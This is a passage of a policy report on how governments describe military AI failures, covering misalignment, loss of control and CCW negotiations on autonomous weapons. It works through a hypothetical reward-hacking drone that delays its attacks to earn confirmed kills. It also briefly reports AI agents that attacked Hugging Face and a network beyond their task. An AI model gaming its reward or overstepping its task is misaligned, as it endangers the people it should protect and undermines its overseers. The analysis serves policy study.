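Writers go into more detail about misuse and misplaced trust than about any other kind of failure. Five of the seven rows in the table have a detailed mark in this category. An officer doesn't need to understand neural networks to know how a tired subordinate behaves when a screen recommends a target. Malfunction appears in every row, but usually as one item in a list.

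The only two marks in the misalignment column depend on a generous reading, because neither passage describes a system whose designers gave it the wrong goal. Burenok's "bad upbringing" concerns only a hypothetical strong AI, and Bayar's remark about weapons that exceed their developer's "algorithmic order" is part of an argument about liability.

The empty cells carry different weight. Only five of the 51 recent articles in Azerbaijan's military journals are known to discuss AI. Suppose Azerbaijani officers did care about misalignment and raised it in one of every ten articles on AI. The chance that five articles would contain no mention is still

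0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

With 30 articles it would be about 4%. Azerbaijan's blank under misalignment is therefore weak evidence of anything.

Israel's row has a different weakness. Anonymous officers supplied nearly all of its detail, against their military's wishes. Without their press interviews, the only detailed mark left would be the one for misplaced trust, which would rest on the experiment with Israeli soldiers. The row is also blank under adversarial attack, but it is hard to believe that nobody in Israeli signals intelligence has thought about poisoned data.

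### Seven more governments

The United Nations printed replies from Egypt, Indonesia, Iran, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Ukraine in the same 2025 report as those of Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. These governments face different enemies and buy from different suppliers, so their replies help show whether the gap is regional.

South Korea comes closest to describing misalignment. It warns that design flaws and unintended biases can lead to "malfunctions or outputs that deviate from intended objectives". Because this wording lists such outputs separately from malfunctions, it could include a system that has not malfunctioned but still produces something nobody wanted. However, South Korea traces these deviations to flaws in the data, the algorithms or the system's architecture, so the warning may refer only to ordinary errors, such as a classifier mislabelling trucks. It proposes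 testing, verification and continuous monitoring, which would help in both cases.

Singapore adopted four principles for military AI in 2021 and linked each to a danger. AI should be reliable because its output may contain errors, robust because malicious actors may exploit it, and safe because it may fail where lives depend on it. It should also be "responsible" because of the risk of "emergent AI behaviour". The term usually refers to behaviour that nobody programmed and that arises from interactions between the parts of a system. For example, two surveillance drones that each keep 200 metres away from other aircraft might gradually push each other off the road they are supposed to watch.

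Neither drone in this example has malfunctioned, and no enemy has interfered. Singapore therefore recognises that emergent behaviour, though sometimes harmless, can be a kind of failure, which most of the other governments miss. It proposes defining each system's intended use, which gives testers something to compare the drones' behaviour with. It also proposes holding developers and users responsible for the outcome, which gives them a reason to look for problems but doesn't tell them how to detect them.

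Egypt writes that AI technologies can "function unpredictably and unexplainably". Its diplomats probably drew on *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (2024), in which the UNIDIR researcher Afina wrote that AI "could function unpredictably, unexpectedly and unexplainably". Both texts also say, in nearly the same words, that the risks can be new or can complicate existing ones. The diplomats may well share the concern, but Egypt's wording is weak evidence that its armed forces arrived at it themselves.

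Egypt is more original on priorities. It wants talks to focus more on command and control and target selection than on logistics and surveillance. It also notes that governments claim to keep control "from a doctrinal standpoint", but that some may be tempted to make their weapons more autonomous.

Ukraine was using AI in a full-scale war when it replied. It warns that excessive reliance on AI could lead to "losing human control over critical military processes". People would lose control by no longer making decisions, even if the software did not resist them. Ukraine's most practical warning is that armies may rush immature AI into weapons, which could then misidentify targets, strike indiscriminately and kill more civilians. Neither Ukraine nor Russia gives an example from the front.

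Indonesia lists "system malfunctions, data bias, target misidentification" among the technical risks. It also uses "existential risks" to mean the danger of AI in nuclear command systems, whereas AI researchers often use the phrase for the danger that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Japan mentions "unintended consequences" as one possible source of escalation. Its reply concentrates on understanding what AI can and cannot do, and on giving each system a well-defined use.

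In its short reply, Iran does not mention technical failure. It argues that "responsible application" is too abstract a term and proposes "peaceful application" instead. The change would not remove the technical risks, because peaceful software, such as a flood forecasting program, can also malfunction.

Two of these seven governments therefore use a phrase that could cover misalignment. None of the other five governments in the table that answered the UN (Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and Türkiye) does, though Pakistan comes closest with a warning about unpredictable outcomes. The difference may be due to chance, since two replies picked at random from the twelve would both come from these seven governments 32% of the time. Shared diplomacy may also have played a part, since South Korea and Singapore co-hosted the 2024 REAIM summit with three other governments.

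### What participants raised at UNIDIR's meetings

Officials may speak more freely in a meeting than in written replies, which pass through many hands. UNIDIR took part in five regional consultations on military AI in 2024, held in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi, Santiago and online. It facilitated five more in 2025, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York, and people could also join two of these online. Türkiye co-hosted the Istanbul meeting in partnership with its National Defence University, and Pakistan co-hosted the Islamabad one. Afina attended all ten.

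In 2024 participants discussed the unpredictability of AI, but also the view that war is uncertain anyway and that commanders must weigh AI's risks against its benefits. This view is reasonable up to a point, since commanders have always had to allow for bad weather and a cunning enemy. But an unpredictable weapon adds to that uncertainty, and is harder to allow for if nobody can explain how it behaves.

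The 2025 participants were more precise. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) reports their warning that design flaws in a system could lead to "deviations from its intended behaviour and, in some cases, malfunctions". In this wording, malfunctions are only some of the cases in which a system does something its designers did not intend. The warning is about as close as participants came to naming misalignment.

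States in several regions also considered it a national priority to address the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and of agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks by itself. Experts from outside government raised both subjects too, and participants wanted future REAIM summits to consider what AGI would mean for international peace.

Afina does not record what these states feared. They may have worried that AGI would escape their control, or that a rival would build it first. Ahmad was thinking mainly of rivalry when he wrote about AGI. Afina also does not name the states, so it is unknown whether Pakistan, Türkiye or any other country in the table was among them. The remarks show that AGI has reached official discussions of military AI, but they are not clear evidence of concern about misalignment.

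An exercise at the 2025 meetings shows how the choices people are given can hide their concerns. Participants imagined buying an electronic warfare system, a swarm of surveillance drones and a decision-support program. For each purchase, they chose three safeguards from a list of ten written by UNIDIR. The list included legal reviews, access to test data and consistent reliability, but no means of stopping a system and no check that it was pursuing the right goal. When participants later suggested their own safeguards, they asked for kill switches, which shut a system down in an emergency.

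### What "loss of control" can mean

The phrase "loss of control" can refer to an enemy's action or to the system's own behaviour. In the first case, an enemy may jam a drone's radio, capture the drone or hack into it, even if its software is sound. In the second, the link works and nobody has interfered, but the system does something its commanders did not intend and they cannot stop it. It may fail to respond to an order to stop, or act faster than anyone can give one.

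Governments also use "loss of control" to describe people handing decisions over to a machine. El Salvador's reply to the UN is unusually clear about this, using the phrase "loss or surrogacy of control". Ukraine's fear of excessive reliance and Pakistan's fear that leaders will have no time to think once war moves at machine speed concern the same problem. In these cases people could still switch the system off but would no longer make the decisions themselves.

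When Sözübir, the Turkish drone commander, called loss of contact with the Akıncı an unacceptable risk, he meant a broken link. Abilova's Azerbaijani phrase probably means the same. "Loss of control" is ambiguous in English too. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons called for designs that would minimise the loss of control "to unauthorized parties", which means hackers or captors. The main exceptions are the Russian authors Burenok and Glukhov, who both worry about software that changes itself until nobody can control it.

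Participants at the 2025 consultations discussed different remedies for the two problems. For agentic AI that behaves in unintended ways, they considered kill switches and alerts to operators when a system departs from its expected performance. They also wanted systems to "fail gracefully", as a phone does when it overheats and turns itself off. They treated self-destruct mechanisms separately, because these keep secrets from an enemy who has hacked or captured a drone.

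The remedies can conflict. Baykar wants the Akıncı to keep fighting when jammed in some situations, but a jammed drone cannot receive a stop command. A kill switch also creates a security risk, because an enemy who stole the code could switch off the whole fleet.

The two kinds of loss can also happen together more often than their separate rates suggest. Suppose a fleet flies 10,000 missions and an enemy jams the link on 2,000 of them. The software does something unintended on 0.1% of the undisturbed missions. Jamming also confuses its navigation, so it does something unintended on 1% of the jammed ones. The total is

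8,000 × 0.001 + 2,000 × 0.01 = 28 incidents.

In 20 of the 28 incidents (71%), the operators cannot send a stop command. A planner who assumed that jamming and misbehaviour were unrelated would expect this in only a fifth of the incidents. A separate timer that makes the drone land after five minutes without contact would help, as long as the misbehaving software could not reset it.

### A check against Britain and the United States

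Britain's reply to the UN also largely omits misalignment. It warns of accidents caused by malfunctions and by the "fragility, brittleness, immaturity or insecurity" of AI systems, of enemies who poison data or corrupt hardware, and of operators who trust the software's output too much. Britain would therefore earn a mark in four of the table's five columns. The closest the reply comes to misalignment is the phrase "unpredictable and opaque behaviour", and the concern there is that rivals might misread each other's intentions.

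The British government knows about misalignment. In its reply, it proudly mentions hosting the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, which produced the Bletchley Declaration. The Bletchley Declaration warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" in the most advanced AI. Britain promoted this idea in civilian diplomacy but left it out of its paper on military AI. India, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the UAE also signed the declaration, so their governments have at least agreed to a text that mentions the problem.

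The United States and its allies have been clearer about what to do when a system behaves unexpectedly. Italy explains in its reply that states endorsing the US-led Political Declaration commit to safeguards that "detect and avoid unintended consequences" and to being able to respond when such consequences occur. NATO has a similar principle called governability. Spain's version requires a way to disconnect or deactivate a system that shows "unplanned or undesired behaviour". These safeguards would help against misalignment, though they come without an explanation of why a system might pursue the wrong goal.

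Israel endorsed the Political Declaration, but the five practical measures in its UN reply do not include the safeguard against unintended consequences. Israel described these measures as "among" those that states should take, so it did not reject the safeguard, but it chose to list others. Türkiye, a NATO member, does not mention governability in its reply. The British and American texts therefore go somewhat further on remedies, but the countries in the table are not the only ones that leave out the cause.

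### Why some failures are missing

Published accounts of how a particular system failed are rare, and the idea of misalignment is nearly absent. These gaps may have different causes.

Exporters' fear of losing sales could explain why reports from Türkiye's manufacturers dwell on autonomy and efficiency, and perhaps why Sözübir called the Bayraktar drones "impeccably reliable", but it doesn't explain the rest of the table. If it were the main cause, exporting countries would write less about failure than their customers do. Yet Azerbaijan, which mostly buys its drones, has no detailed marks, while Israel, a large exporter, has the most. Buyers also have reasons to keep quiet, since a ministry that complains about a drone admits that it bought the wrong one and tells its enemies about the weakness. And an author could discuss misalignment in general terms, without naming a product, and not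 hurt sales.

Secrecy explains the shortage of cases better. Officers have largely discussed general dangers in public, kept quiet about error rates and accidents, and revealed details only through leaks or anonymous interviews, as one would expect if secrecy were the cause. None of these militaries has published an error rate for a named targeting system, and the fullest accounts come from Israeli officers who spoke without permission. Russian authors turn to foreign examples even though their own army has years of experience in Ukraine. Afina reports that a few states at the 2025 consultations argued that some topics were too sensitive for policy circles and should stay with defence officials.

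Secrecy can explain why these writings leave out accidents, but it does little to explain why they leave out misalignment. Civilian researchers regularly publish on misalignment, so a general article about it would reveal no military secrets. Writers in several of these countries also discuss data poisoning, which is at least as sensitive.

Military planners are also trained to ask who might attack them, which should make adversarial attack the best-covered kind of failure and lead authors to notice faults mainly in other countries' systems. The evidence is mixed. Puranen and Kukkola found that Russian scholars worry largely about what rivals could do with AI, and Indian institutes illustrate automation bias with other countries' wars. In the Islamabad exercise, many participants wanted the buyer to take over all maintenance from the supplier, and almost nobody voted for independent reviews.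 One reason was fear that outsiders might interfere with the systems or exploit weak points.

But only two rows in the table are marked as discussing attacks in detail, compared with five for misuse or misplaced trust. Glukhov and Sözübir both criticised how their own side's operators might behave. A habit of looking for enemies may make misalignment easier to overlook, because misalignment has no culprit, but the habit has not stopped officers from writing about other mistakes that can happen without an enemy.

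If differences in vocabulary hide some mentions of misalignment, the same idea should appear under other names, and the gap should be smallest among authors who write in English. The first expectation is partly correct. Burenok wrote of "bad upbringing" and Singapore of "emergent AI behaviour", and a search for the word "misalignment" would miss both. Participants in 2025 asked for shared glossaries across languages and professions, so they had evidently run into this problem.

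The second expectation fails because Indian officers and analysts write much of their work in English, yet India's row is blank under misalignment. British officials, also writing in English, left the idea out too. Profession may matter more than language. Researchers who study misalignment mostly work for AI companies, universities and civilian institutes, while defence ministries employ weapons engineers and lawyers. At the 2025 meetings, some participants suggested learning from "AI safety circles", which implies the two groups did not yet talk much.

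The simplest explanation for this gap is that these armed forces have mostly used narrow systems. A drone that follows waypoints and a program that recognises tanks don't make plans, so their users have little reason to worry that the software will pursue goals they didn't intend. If this is right, authors should raise misalignment mainly when they imagine more capable machines. Burenok did so, and Sözübir dismissed a machine uprising as unlikely in the short term. Some participants in 2025 compared an AI malfunction to a missile that doesn't fly as intended. The use of narrow systems would also explain why Britain's paper has the same gap.

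Narrow systems can also be misaligned. Puscas's truck-reporting drone was narrower than Lavender, but soldiers would probably call it faulty or badly programmed. If a border camera had learned to ignore people in remote gullies, the patrol would report poor detection, and an engineer might fix it without asking what the developers had rewarded. Some cases of misalignment may therefore already be recorded as malfunctions in maintenance logs.

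Of the five explanations, this one best fits the near-absence of misalignment, and it may soon be possible to test it. Armed forces are beginning to use language models for intelligence and decision support, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face showed that capable software can carry out an attack without being ordered to. If misalignment is rarely discussed because military systems are narrow, the first detailed military articles on it should come from forces that use AI agents for intelligence or cyber operations, rather than from those with the most drones. If such forces use agents for several years and their journals still don't mention misalignment, the explanation is probably wrong.

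## What the differences mean for international rules

Russia, India, Pakistan, Türkiye and Israel describe AI failure in different ways, but they have to agree on the same wording under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), because its 128 parties decide by consensus. In November 2026 the parties gave experts two more years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, but left open whether it will be legally binding.

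A government can value a safeguard and still oppose other states' efforts to make it an international rule. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Russia, Israel, the United States, France and Britain voted against it. Yet Russian missile officers insist on the same kind of human control, so Russia's vote is poor evidence that it wants software to launch missiles.

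### How the eight states voted

The Assembly voted on two other AI resolutions the same day. Resolution 80/57 called on the CCW parties to complete the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons "with a view to future negotiations". Resolution 80/58 dealt with military AI in general and arranged three days of talks in Geneva.

The votes in the table come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), which lists the states that voted against each resolution or abstained. "Yes or absent" means a state is on neither list. About nine in ten of these states voted in favour, and the rest did not vote. The last column gives each government's stated view of a binding instrument on autonomous weapons.

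| State | Autonomous weapons (80/57) | Military AI (80/58) | Binding instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | No | No | Opposes |
| India | Yes or absent | Yes or absent | Prefers a political declaration |
| Pakistan | Yes or absent | Co-sponsor | Supports |
| Türkiye | Abstained | Co-sponsor | Opposes |
| Israel | No | No | Opposes |
| Azerbaijan | Yes or absent | Yes or absent | Not found |
| Saudi Arabia | Abstained | Abstained | Not found |
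| United Arab Emirates | Yes or absent | Yes or absent | Not found |

Türkiye's two positions are consistent, because the resolution it co-sponsored only opened discussions, while the one it abstained on pointed towards negotiations. Pakistan went further than any other state in the table. Bruun and colleagues list it among the 42 countries that declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the experts' draft.

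India and Israel have moved in opposite directions on autonomous weapons resolutions. In 2023, India voted against the first one in the Assembly's disarmament committee, known as the First Committee, and Israel abstained, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). By 2025 India no longer opposed such a resolution, but Israel did. The United States also switched to voting no that year. Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration in Washington and rising tensions probably explain part of both shifts, along with objections to particular wording.

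Russia said in its Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), which explained its vote that year, that it had opposed the resolution both years because the text pursued an unacceptable goal. The First Committee voted on autonomous weapons again in October 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the number in favour, but that total alone does not show whether any of the eight changed sides.

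### The June talks in Geneva

The talks arranged by resolution 80/58 took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. They were the first UN meeting devoted to military AI as a whole, covering decision-support systems as well as weapons. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that many participants worried about escalation and civilian deaths, because faster combat leaves less time for human judgement and lets errors and malfunctions cause more harm. Pakistan had described largely the same dangers in its reply to the UN.

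Participants disagreed about remedies, suggesting measures that ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia's representative rejected any binding measure, and the United States did not attend. Most participants agreed that more talks would be useful.

The Assembly had asked for a factual summary of the meeting, as UNODA notes, but not for recommendations. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states use the following months to consider what the Assembly should do next. No follow-up resolution from the autumn is widely known yet. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, think the June meeting could lead to a single, more permanent forum for military AI. They see the patchwork of existing initiatives and the great powers' reluctance to make rules together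 as obstacles.

### How the CCW reached its compromise

Russia blocked the agenda at the start of the CCW conference on 16 November because of a disagreement about observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia had also tried to exclude observers from the expert talks in 2023. This time its objections forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and the negotiators finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November.

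About 100 countries wanted negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 halfway through the conference. Russia, Israel and the United States opposed such negotiations, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). A diplomat from a country that wanted new law said the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

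The Swiss foreign ministry was more positive. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a statement in which the ministry welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument. Both descriptions are fair. Under the earlier mandate, experts were to formulate "elements" of an instrument, so drafting one is a step forward. But a document that only recommends good practice could also satisfy the new mandate.

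India's position is less clear. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) reports that in September Lex International named India, along with the United States, Russia and Israel, among the main opponents of negotiations. Lex International funds advocacy on such issues and is not neutral, but its description fits India's preference for a political declaration. Türkiye was more explicit. According to a United Nations transcript of the experts' September session, its delegate said the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one.

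Consensus gives such objections great weight. If each of 128 governments had only a 1% chance of blocking a text, and they decided independently, the chance that nobody would block it would be

0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 28%.

Real governments influence one another, and a hesitant state can let a larger one object on its behalf. Still, the calculation may help explain why negotiators spent hours of the last night on a few words.

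Opponents also do much of the drafting. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recorded who spoke at the experts' March 2026 session. Russia spoke most often and Pakistan third most. India, Israel and Türkiye each spoke at least five times, while Azerbaijan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were not among the 26 most active countries. These three have bought weapons without seeing the test data, so the negotiators may be hearing too little from buyers.

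By September, 76 states had backed negotiations on the experts' text. Seventy of them belong to the CCW, about 55% of its parties. They could move the talks to the General Assembly, which does not need consensus, or take them outside the UN, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A treaty made either way could have clearer rules. But Russia, Israel and the United States would probably stay out, in which case it would not bind some of the states that make and use the most advanced weapons. If India stayed out too, Pakistan would face an awkward choice about whether to join.

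### What the experts' text says

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as their chair confirmed in a United Nations transcript. Their drafts had two tiers, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with international humanitarian law and limit all others. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered during the session, called this structure a valuable framework.

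The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) pointed to two provisions in the session's opening draft. One prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law requires. The other requires predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The adopted wording may be weaker. Governments had not published it when they announced the agreement, and campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it.

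The text also uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which the chair chose as a compromise between states that wanted "meaningful human control" and states that found this too strict. Bruun and colleagues report that most governments accepted the compromise but disagreed about what it does. Pakistan, Austria and the ICRC argued that IHL already implicitly requires such control. The United States saw the phrase as useful guidance on complying with IHL. India and Israel asked whether people would have to exercise this judgement and control during design, deployment and use alike.

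Türkiye said in September that it reads the references to control and judgement as creating no new legal standard and not requiring constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. A year earlier, it had told the UN that human control must remain central. The two statements are compatible, but a Turkish manufacturer and a Pakistani diplomat could take the same sentence to allow very different weapons.

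### Can reliability be a legal standard?

Supporters of a legal standard argue that nobody can judge a weapon's effects without knowing how it behaves. In comments on the draft, Stop Killer Robots says that understanding these effects depends partly on the weapon's reliability and predictability, and that a binding instrument should turn all provisions for preventing harm into legal requirements. Russia calls terms such as reliability and predictability subjective. Israel accepts that they matter in practice but does not accept them as rules.

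The objectors have a strong case against a fixed maximum failure rate. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If each trial destroyed a munition worth $20,000 (an invented price), the tests would cost $60 million, and a strict inspector would ask for them again after every retraining. Rich countries with large test ranges could afford this more easily than Pakistan or Azerbaijan. Russia would then be right to suspect that technical standards favour the leading powers, whatever its motives for saying so.

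However, deleting the word "reliability" would not remove the need for error rates. A commander who sends 50 autonomous drones into a district should expect one wrong attack if the drones choose a wrong target 2% of the time, and five if the rate is 10%. A commander who has no idea which rate is right cannot anticipate the effects. A government that accepts the prohibition on weapons with unforeseeable effects therefore accepts that its officers need error rates, even if it calls them something else.

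Russia or Israel could reply that its commanders need the figures but other governments do not, because an enemy who learns that a drone fails in fog will attack in fog. This is a better objection than subjectivity, and it would allow a different kind of rule. The instrument could require each state to establish a weapon's error rates under stated conditions and to use the weapon only in similar conditions, without setting a pass mark or requiring publication. However, outsiders could not check whether a state had done the tests honestly or had done them at all.

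### Should rules address uses or technology?

Bruun and colleagues report that many of the governments that answered the UN's request, like India, wanted rules based on how the technology is applied and used rather than on the technology itself. But many also wanted rules to cover a system's whole life, including design, development and procurement, so some rules would apply before the system is used.

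The *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), an earlier version of the experts' draft, combined the two approaches. States could use autonomous weapons only in accordance with IHL, and could not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully. They could keep a minimum number of these weapons for training and developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy them afterwards.

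The second rule would prohibit few weapons, even though it looks like a ban on technology, because a missile that cannot tell a fishing boat from a patrol boat is still lawful in waters where nobody fishes. Only a rule about use would forbid firing it outside a busy harbour. This supports India's position.

The best argument on the other side is that a duty on makers to test their software and pass on the results would protect every customer. A rule about use leaves each buyer to discover a hidden fault separately, perhaps by killing someone. India, which buys many of its weapons and wants to export more, would have something to gain from a duty on makers, and such a duty need not restrict its access to foreign chips or models.

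Definitions can settle much of this dispute before anyone argues about the rules. India, Japan and Singapore want the text to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, because they fear it would otherwise cover ordinary guided missiles. Britain, Switzerland and others answer that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" could narrow the text too much. For example, a drone might receive a list of vehicles from a separate program, pick one and attack it. A lawyer could argue that India's definition excludes this drone because it did not identify anything.

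The word "lethal" raises a similar problem. Russia, Israel, China and the United States insisted on keeping it because it is in the group's mandate. Most states wanted to drop it, since a weapon that blinds people or wrecks a power station may not kill anyone directly. The ICRC proposed adding that weapons without lethal effects are not automatically excluded, and Israel and the United States at first supported this.

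No version of the definition of autonomous weapons covers decision-support systems such as Gospel and Lavender, which have provided the most detailed public evidence of failure in war. The experts with a mandate to write rules are therefore working on autonomous weapons, for which there is little public evidence, while governments have discussed decision-support systems at the UN only informally. An army could also involve an officer in the decision for twenty seconds and argue that the instrument does not cover its system.

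### Who may define "responsible"?

Outside the UN, groups of governments have written their own accounts of responsible military AI. At the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a 20-point declaration. It called for human oversight of AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). Capacity names seven of the signatories, none of which is among the eight states in the table, but the other 28 could include some of those states.

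Russia objects that one group of states should not set standards for everyone, and others partly share this worry. According to Bruun and colleagues, the Secretary-General's report records a view that initiatives outside the UN, though useful, could cause fragmentation and weaken more inclusive efforts. A term such as "responsible" also sounds like praise, so if 35 governments define it, the others may look irresponsible merely for not taking part.

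Defenders of these initiatives can answer that somebody has to write a first draft, and that no state has to sign it. The Netherlands and South Korea, which started the REAIM summits, then took the subject to the General Assembly, where every member has a vote. The Dutch delegate who presented resolution 80/58 said its sponsors did "not presume a fixed endpoint", according to a United Nations transcript. Russia voted against the resolution anyway. That makes its complaint about exclusion less convincing, although it could argue that the sponsors were bringing their own vocabulary to the Assembly. In the CCW, unlike in the Assembly, Russia can block any text.

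Washington's behaviour complicates the idea that a Western bloc imposes its rules. The United States led the 2023 Political Declaration, but then voted against resolution 80/58, declined to sign the declaration in A Coruña and missed the June talks. Israel endorsed the 2023 declaration but also voted against 80/58. Russia opposed UN resolutions on military AI too, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A standard that depends on one government's leadership can lose its main supporter after an election, so even those who like the standard have a reason to want a wider forum.

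The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, explained the reluctance to sign as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by breaking an agreement, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither broke it. The comparison works for safeguards that slow an army down, because an army that waits for a person to approve each strike may lose to an enemy that does not. It works less well for testing, because an army benefits from learning that its drones sometimes mistake its own trucks for enemy ones, even if its rival tests nothing. Governments could therefore accept some of what the declaration calls responsible without waiting for their rivals.

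### A drone that passes its legal review

None of these disputes is about misalignment, so international rules based on human control and international humanitarian law would cover misalignment only incidentally.

In a hypothetical case, an army wants to protect a town, so it orders an autonomous drone to hunt rocket launchers in an area ten kilometres wide. The drone's designers train its software in simulation and reward it for every confirmed launcher it destroys. A launcher is easiest to confirm just after it fires, when its tubes are hot and the smoke leads back to the truck, so the software learns to wait for the launch. On the test range, crews fire within a minute of driving out, so nobody notices the delay. The drone destroys 290 of 300 launchers in the tests and never attacks a civilian vehicle, and the lawyers approve it. In the war, it circles above a loaded launcher for twenty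 minutes while the crew prepares, and attacks only after the crew has fired forty rockets at the town.

The drone pursues confirmed kills, but its commanders wanted the town to be safe. Another 3,000 trials on the same range would not have revealed this difference, because the two goals called for almost the same action there, though a single trial with a slow crew might have revealed it.

International humanitarian law does not help here, because the drone attacked a military target and harmed no civilians, and it was the enemy who fired at the town. A Russian or Israeli lawyer could reasonably say that a weapon that protects its own side badly is a matter for engineers, not humanitarian law.

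That answer is weaker if the software learns something else. For example, launcher crews might drive to a certain village to reload, where they park and are easy to confirm as targets, and the drone might start waiting for them there. Its attacks would then endanger villagers, so the rules on proportionality would apply, as would the proposed ban on weapons whose effects commanders cannot anticipate. The drafts therefore cover misalignment, whatever its cause, when it harms people whom IHL protects.

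Even then, the ban would take effect late. Before the first attack on the village, the commanders had 300 trials and a legal opinion that suggested they could anticipate the effects. They would have little excuse for continuing once they knew about the problem, but someone would have to notice it first. If crews used the village on one mission in 50, and the army flew 1,000 missions before anyone compared the recordings, the drone would have attacked there about 20 times.

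Human control might shorten that delay, depending on which country's interpretation of it prevails. Türkiye's would probably allow the army to let the drone wait with nobody watching. Pakistan's would make it easier to argue that someone must supervise the drone and be able to recall it. But an operator who saw the drone circling might mistake this for caution and approve of it.

A reliability requirement would not expose the problem, because the drone delays its attacks every time. Requiring predictability and explainability would be more useful. If engineers had to explain the delay, they might find the reward that trained the drone to wait. Requiring traceability would at least preserve the recordings. Russia objects to the terms "predictability", "explainability" and "traceability".

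The experts could close much of the gap without using the word "misalignment". A clause could require states to write down a weapon's purpose before the legal review and test whether its behaviour serves that purpose, including in situations that reward shortcuts. It could also require them to keep checking after the weapon enters service, repeat the review after retraining, and suspend use when the weapon departs from its purpose and nobody can explain why. The Political Declaration already includes a related safeguard against unintended consequences.

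Such a clause would still apply only to autonomous weapons, however well the experts worded it. An instrument on lethal weapons would probably not cover a military AI agent that broke into a computer network outside its task, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

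## Which confidence-building measures the differences leave open

Rival militaries can warn each other about a stray weapon without agreeing on what makes AI dangerous. Argüello (2026) argues in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* that cooperation should aim first at predictability, which governments can want even if they don't trust each other. Argüello heads NPSGLOBAL, a foundation that works on global security, and presented the idea at the June talks in Geneva.

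Five measures could work on that basis: notifying neighbours of incidents, exchanging testing methods, comparing legal reviews, putting safety terms into arms sales, and pledging to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. States could adopt any of these without waiting for the CCW experts to finish drafting.

### Notification of incidents

Under one such measure, a state that loses control of a weapon would call any neighbour the weapon might reach, share what it knows, and follow up after an investigation. Argüello proposes named contacts, agreed procedures, voluntary reporting of serious incidents, and ways to tell accidents, malfunctions and deliberate acts apart. *Responsible by Design* (2025), a report by GC REAIM, a global commission launched by the Dutch government, calls for a legally binding "AI Incidents Agreement". Russia rejected any binding measure in Geneva, so a voluntary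 arrangement has better prospects there.

Negotiators of an agreement about "AI failures" would soon disagree over definitions. The Russian general Burenok, for example, would not count many drones as AI. An agreement covering any uncrewed weapon that crosses a border or fires without an order would be easier to reach, since a neighbour can often observe such events whatever caused them.

India and Pakistan have already accepted a similar measure. In a 1991 airspace agreement, each promised to investigate inadvertent violations promptly and to inform the other air force's headquarters of the results "without delay", but that promise guaranteed very little in March 2022.

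### The missile that landed near Mian Channu

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. The launch involved no known AI. Pakistan's air defence centre picked up the missile while it was still over India, according to Aaj News' *India says reviewing procedures after missile accidentally fired into Pakistan*.

The political scientist Christopher Clary describes the flight in his War on the Rocks article *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch*. The missile flew southwest from near the Indian city of Sirsa, gradually turned right towards Pakistan and crashed near the city of Mian Channu, more than 100 kilometres beyond the border. It was apparently unarmed, hurt nobody and flew for less than seven minutes.

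Pakistan's military described the flight at a press conference the next day. India acknowledged it only on 11 March, when the Defence Ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during maintenance, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). The two armies have a hotline for such emergencies, but the nuclear expert Rakesh Sood says in Outlook India's *India accidental firing of missile into Pakistan* that India does not appear to have used it. A retired Indian officer quoted in The Wire's *India needs to come clean on accidental firing of missile* thought India had used it, but The Wire could not confirm this. India's defence minister told parliament, according to Rediff (2022), that it was "later learnt" that the missile had landed in Pakistan, but he did not say how much later.

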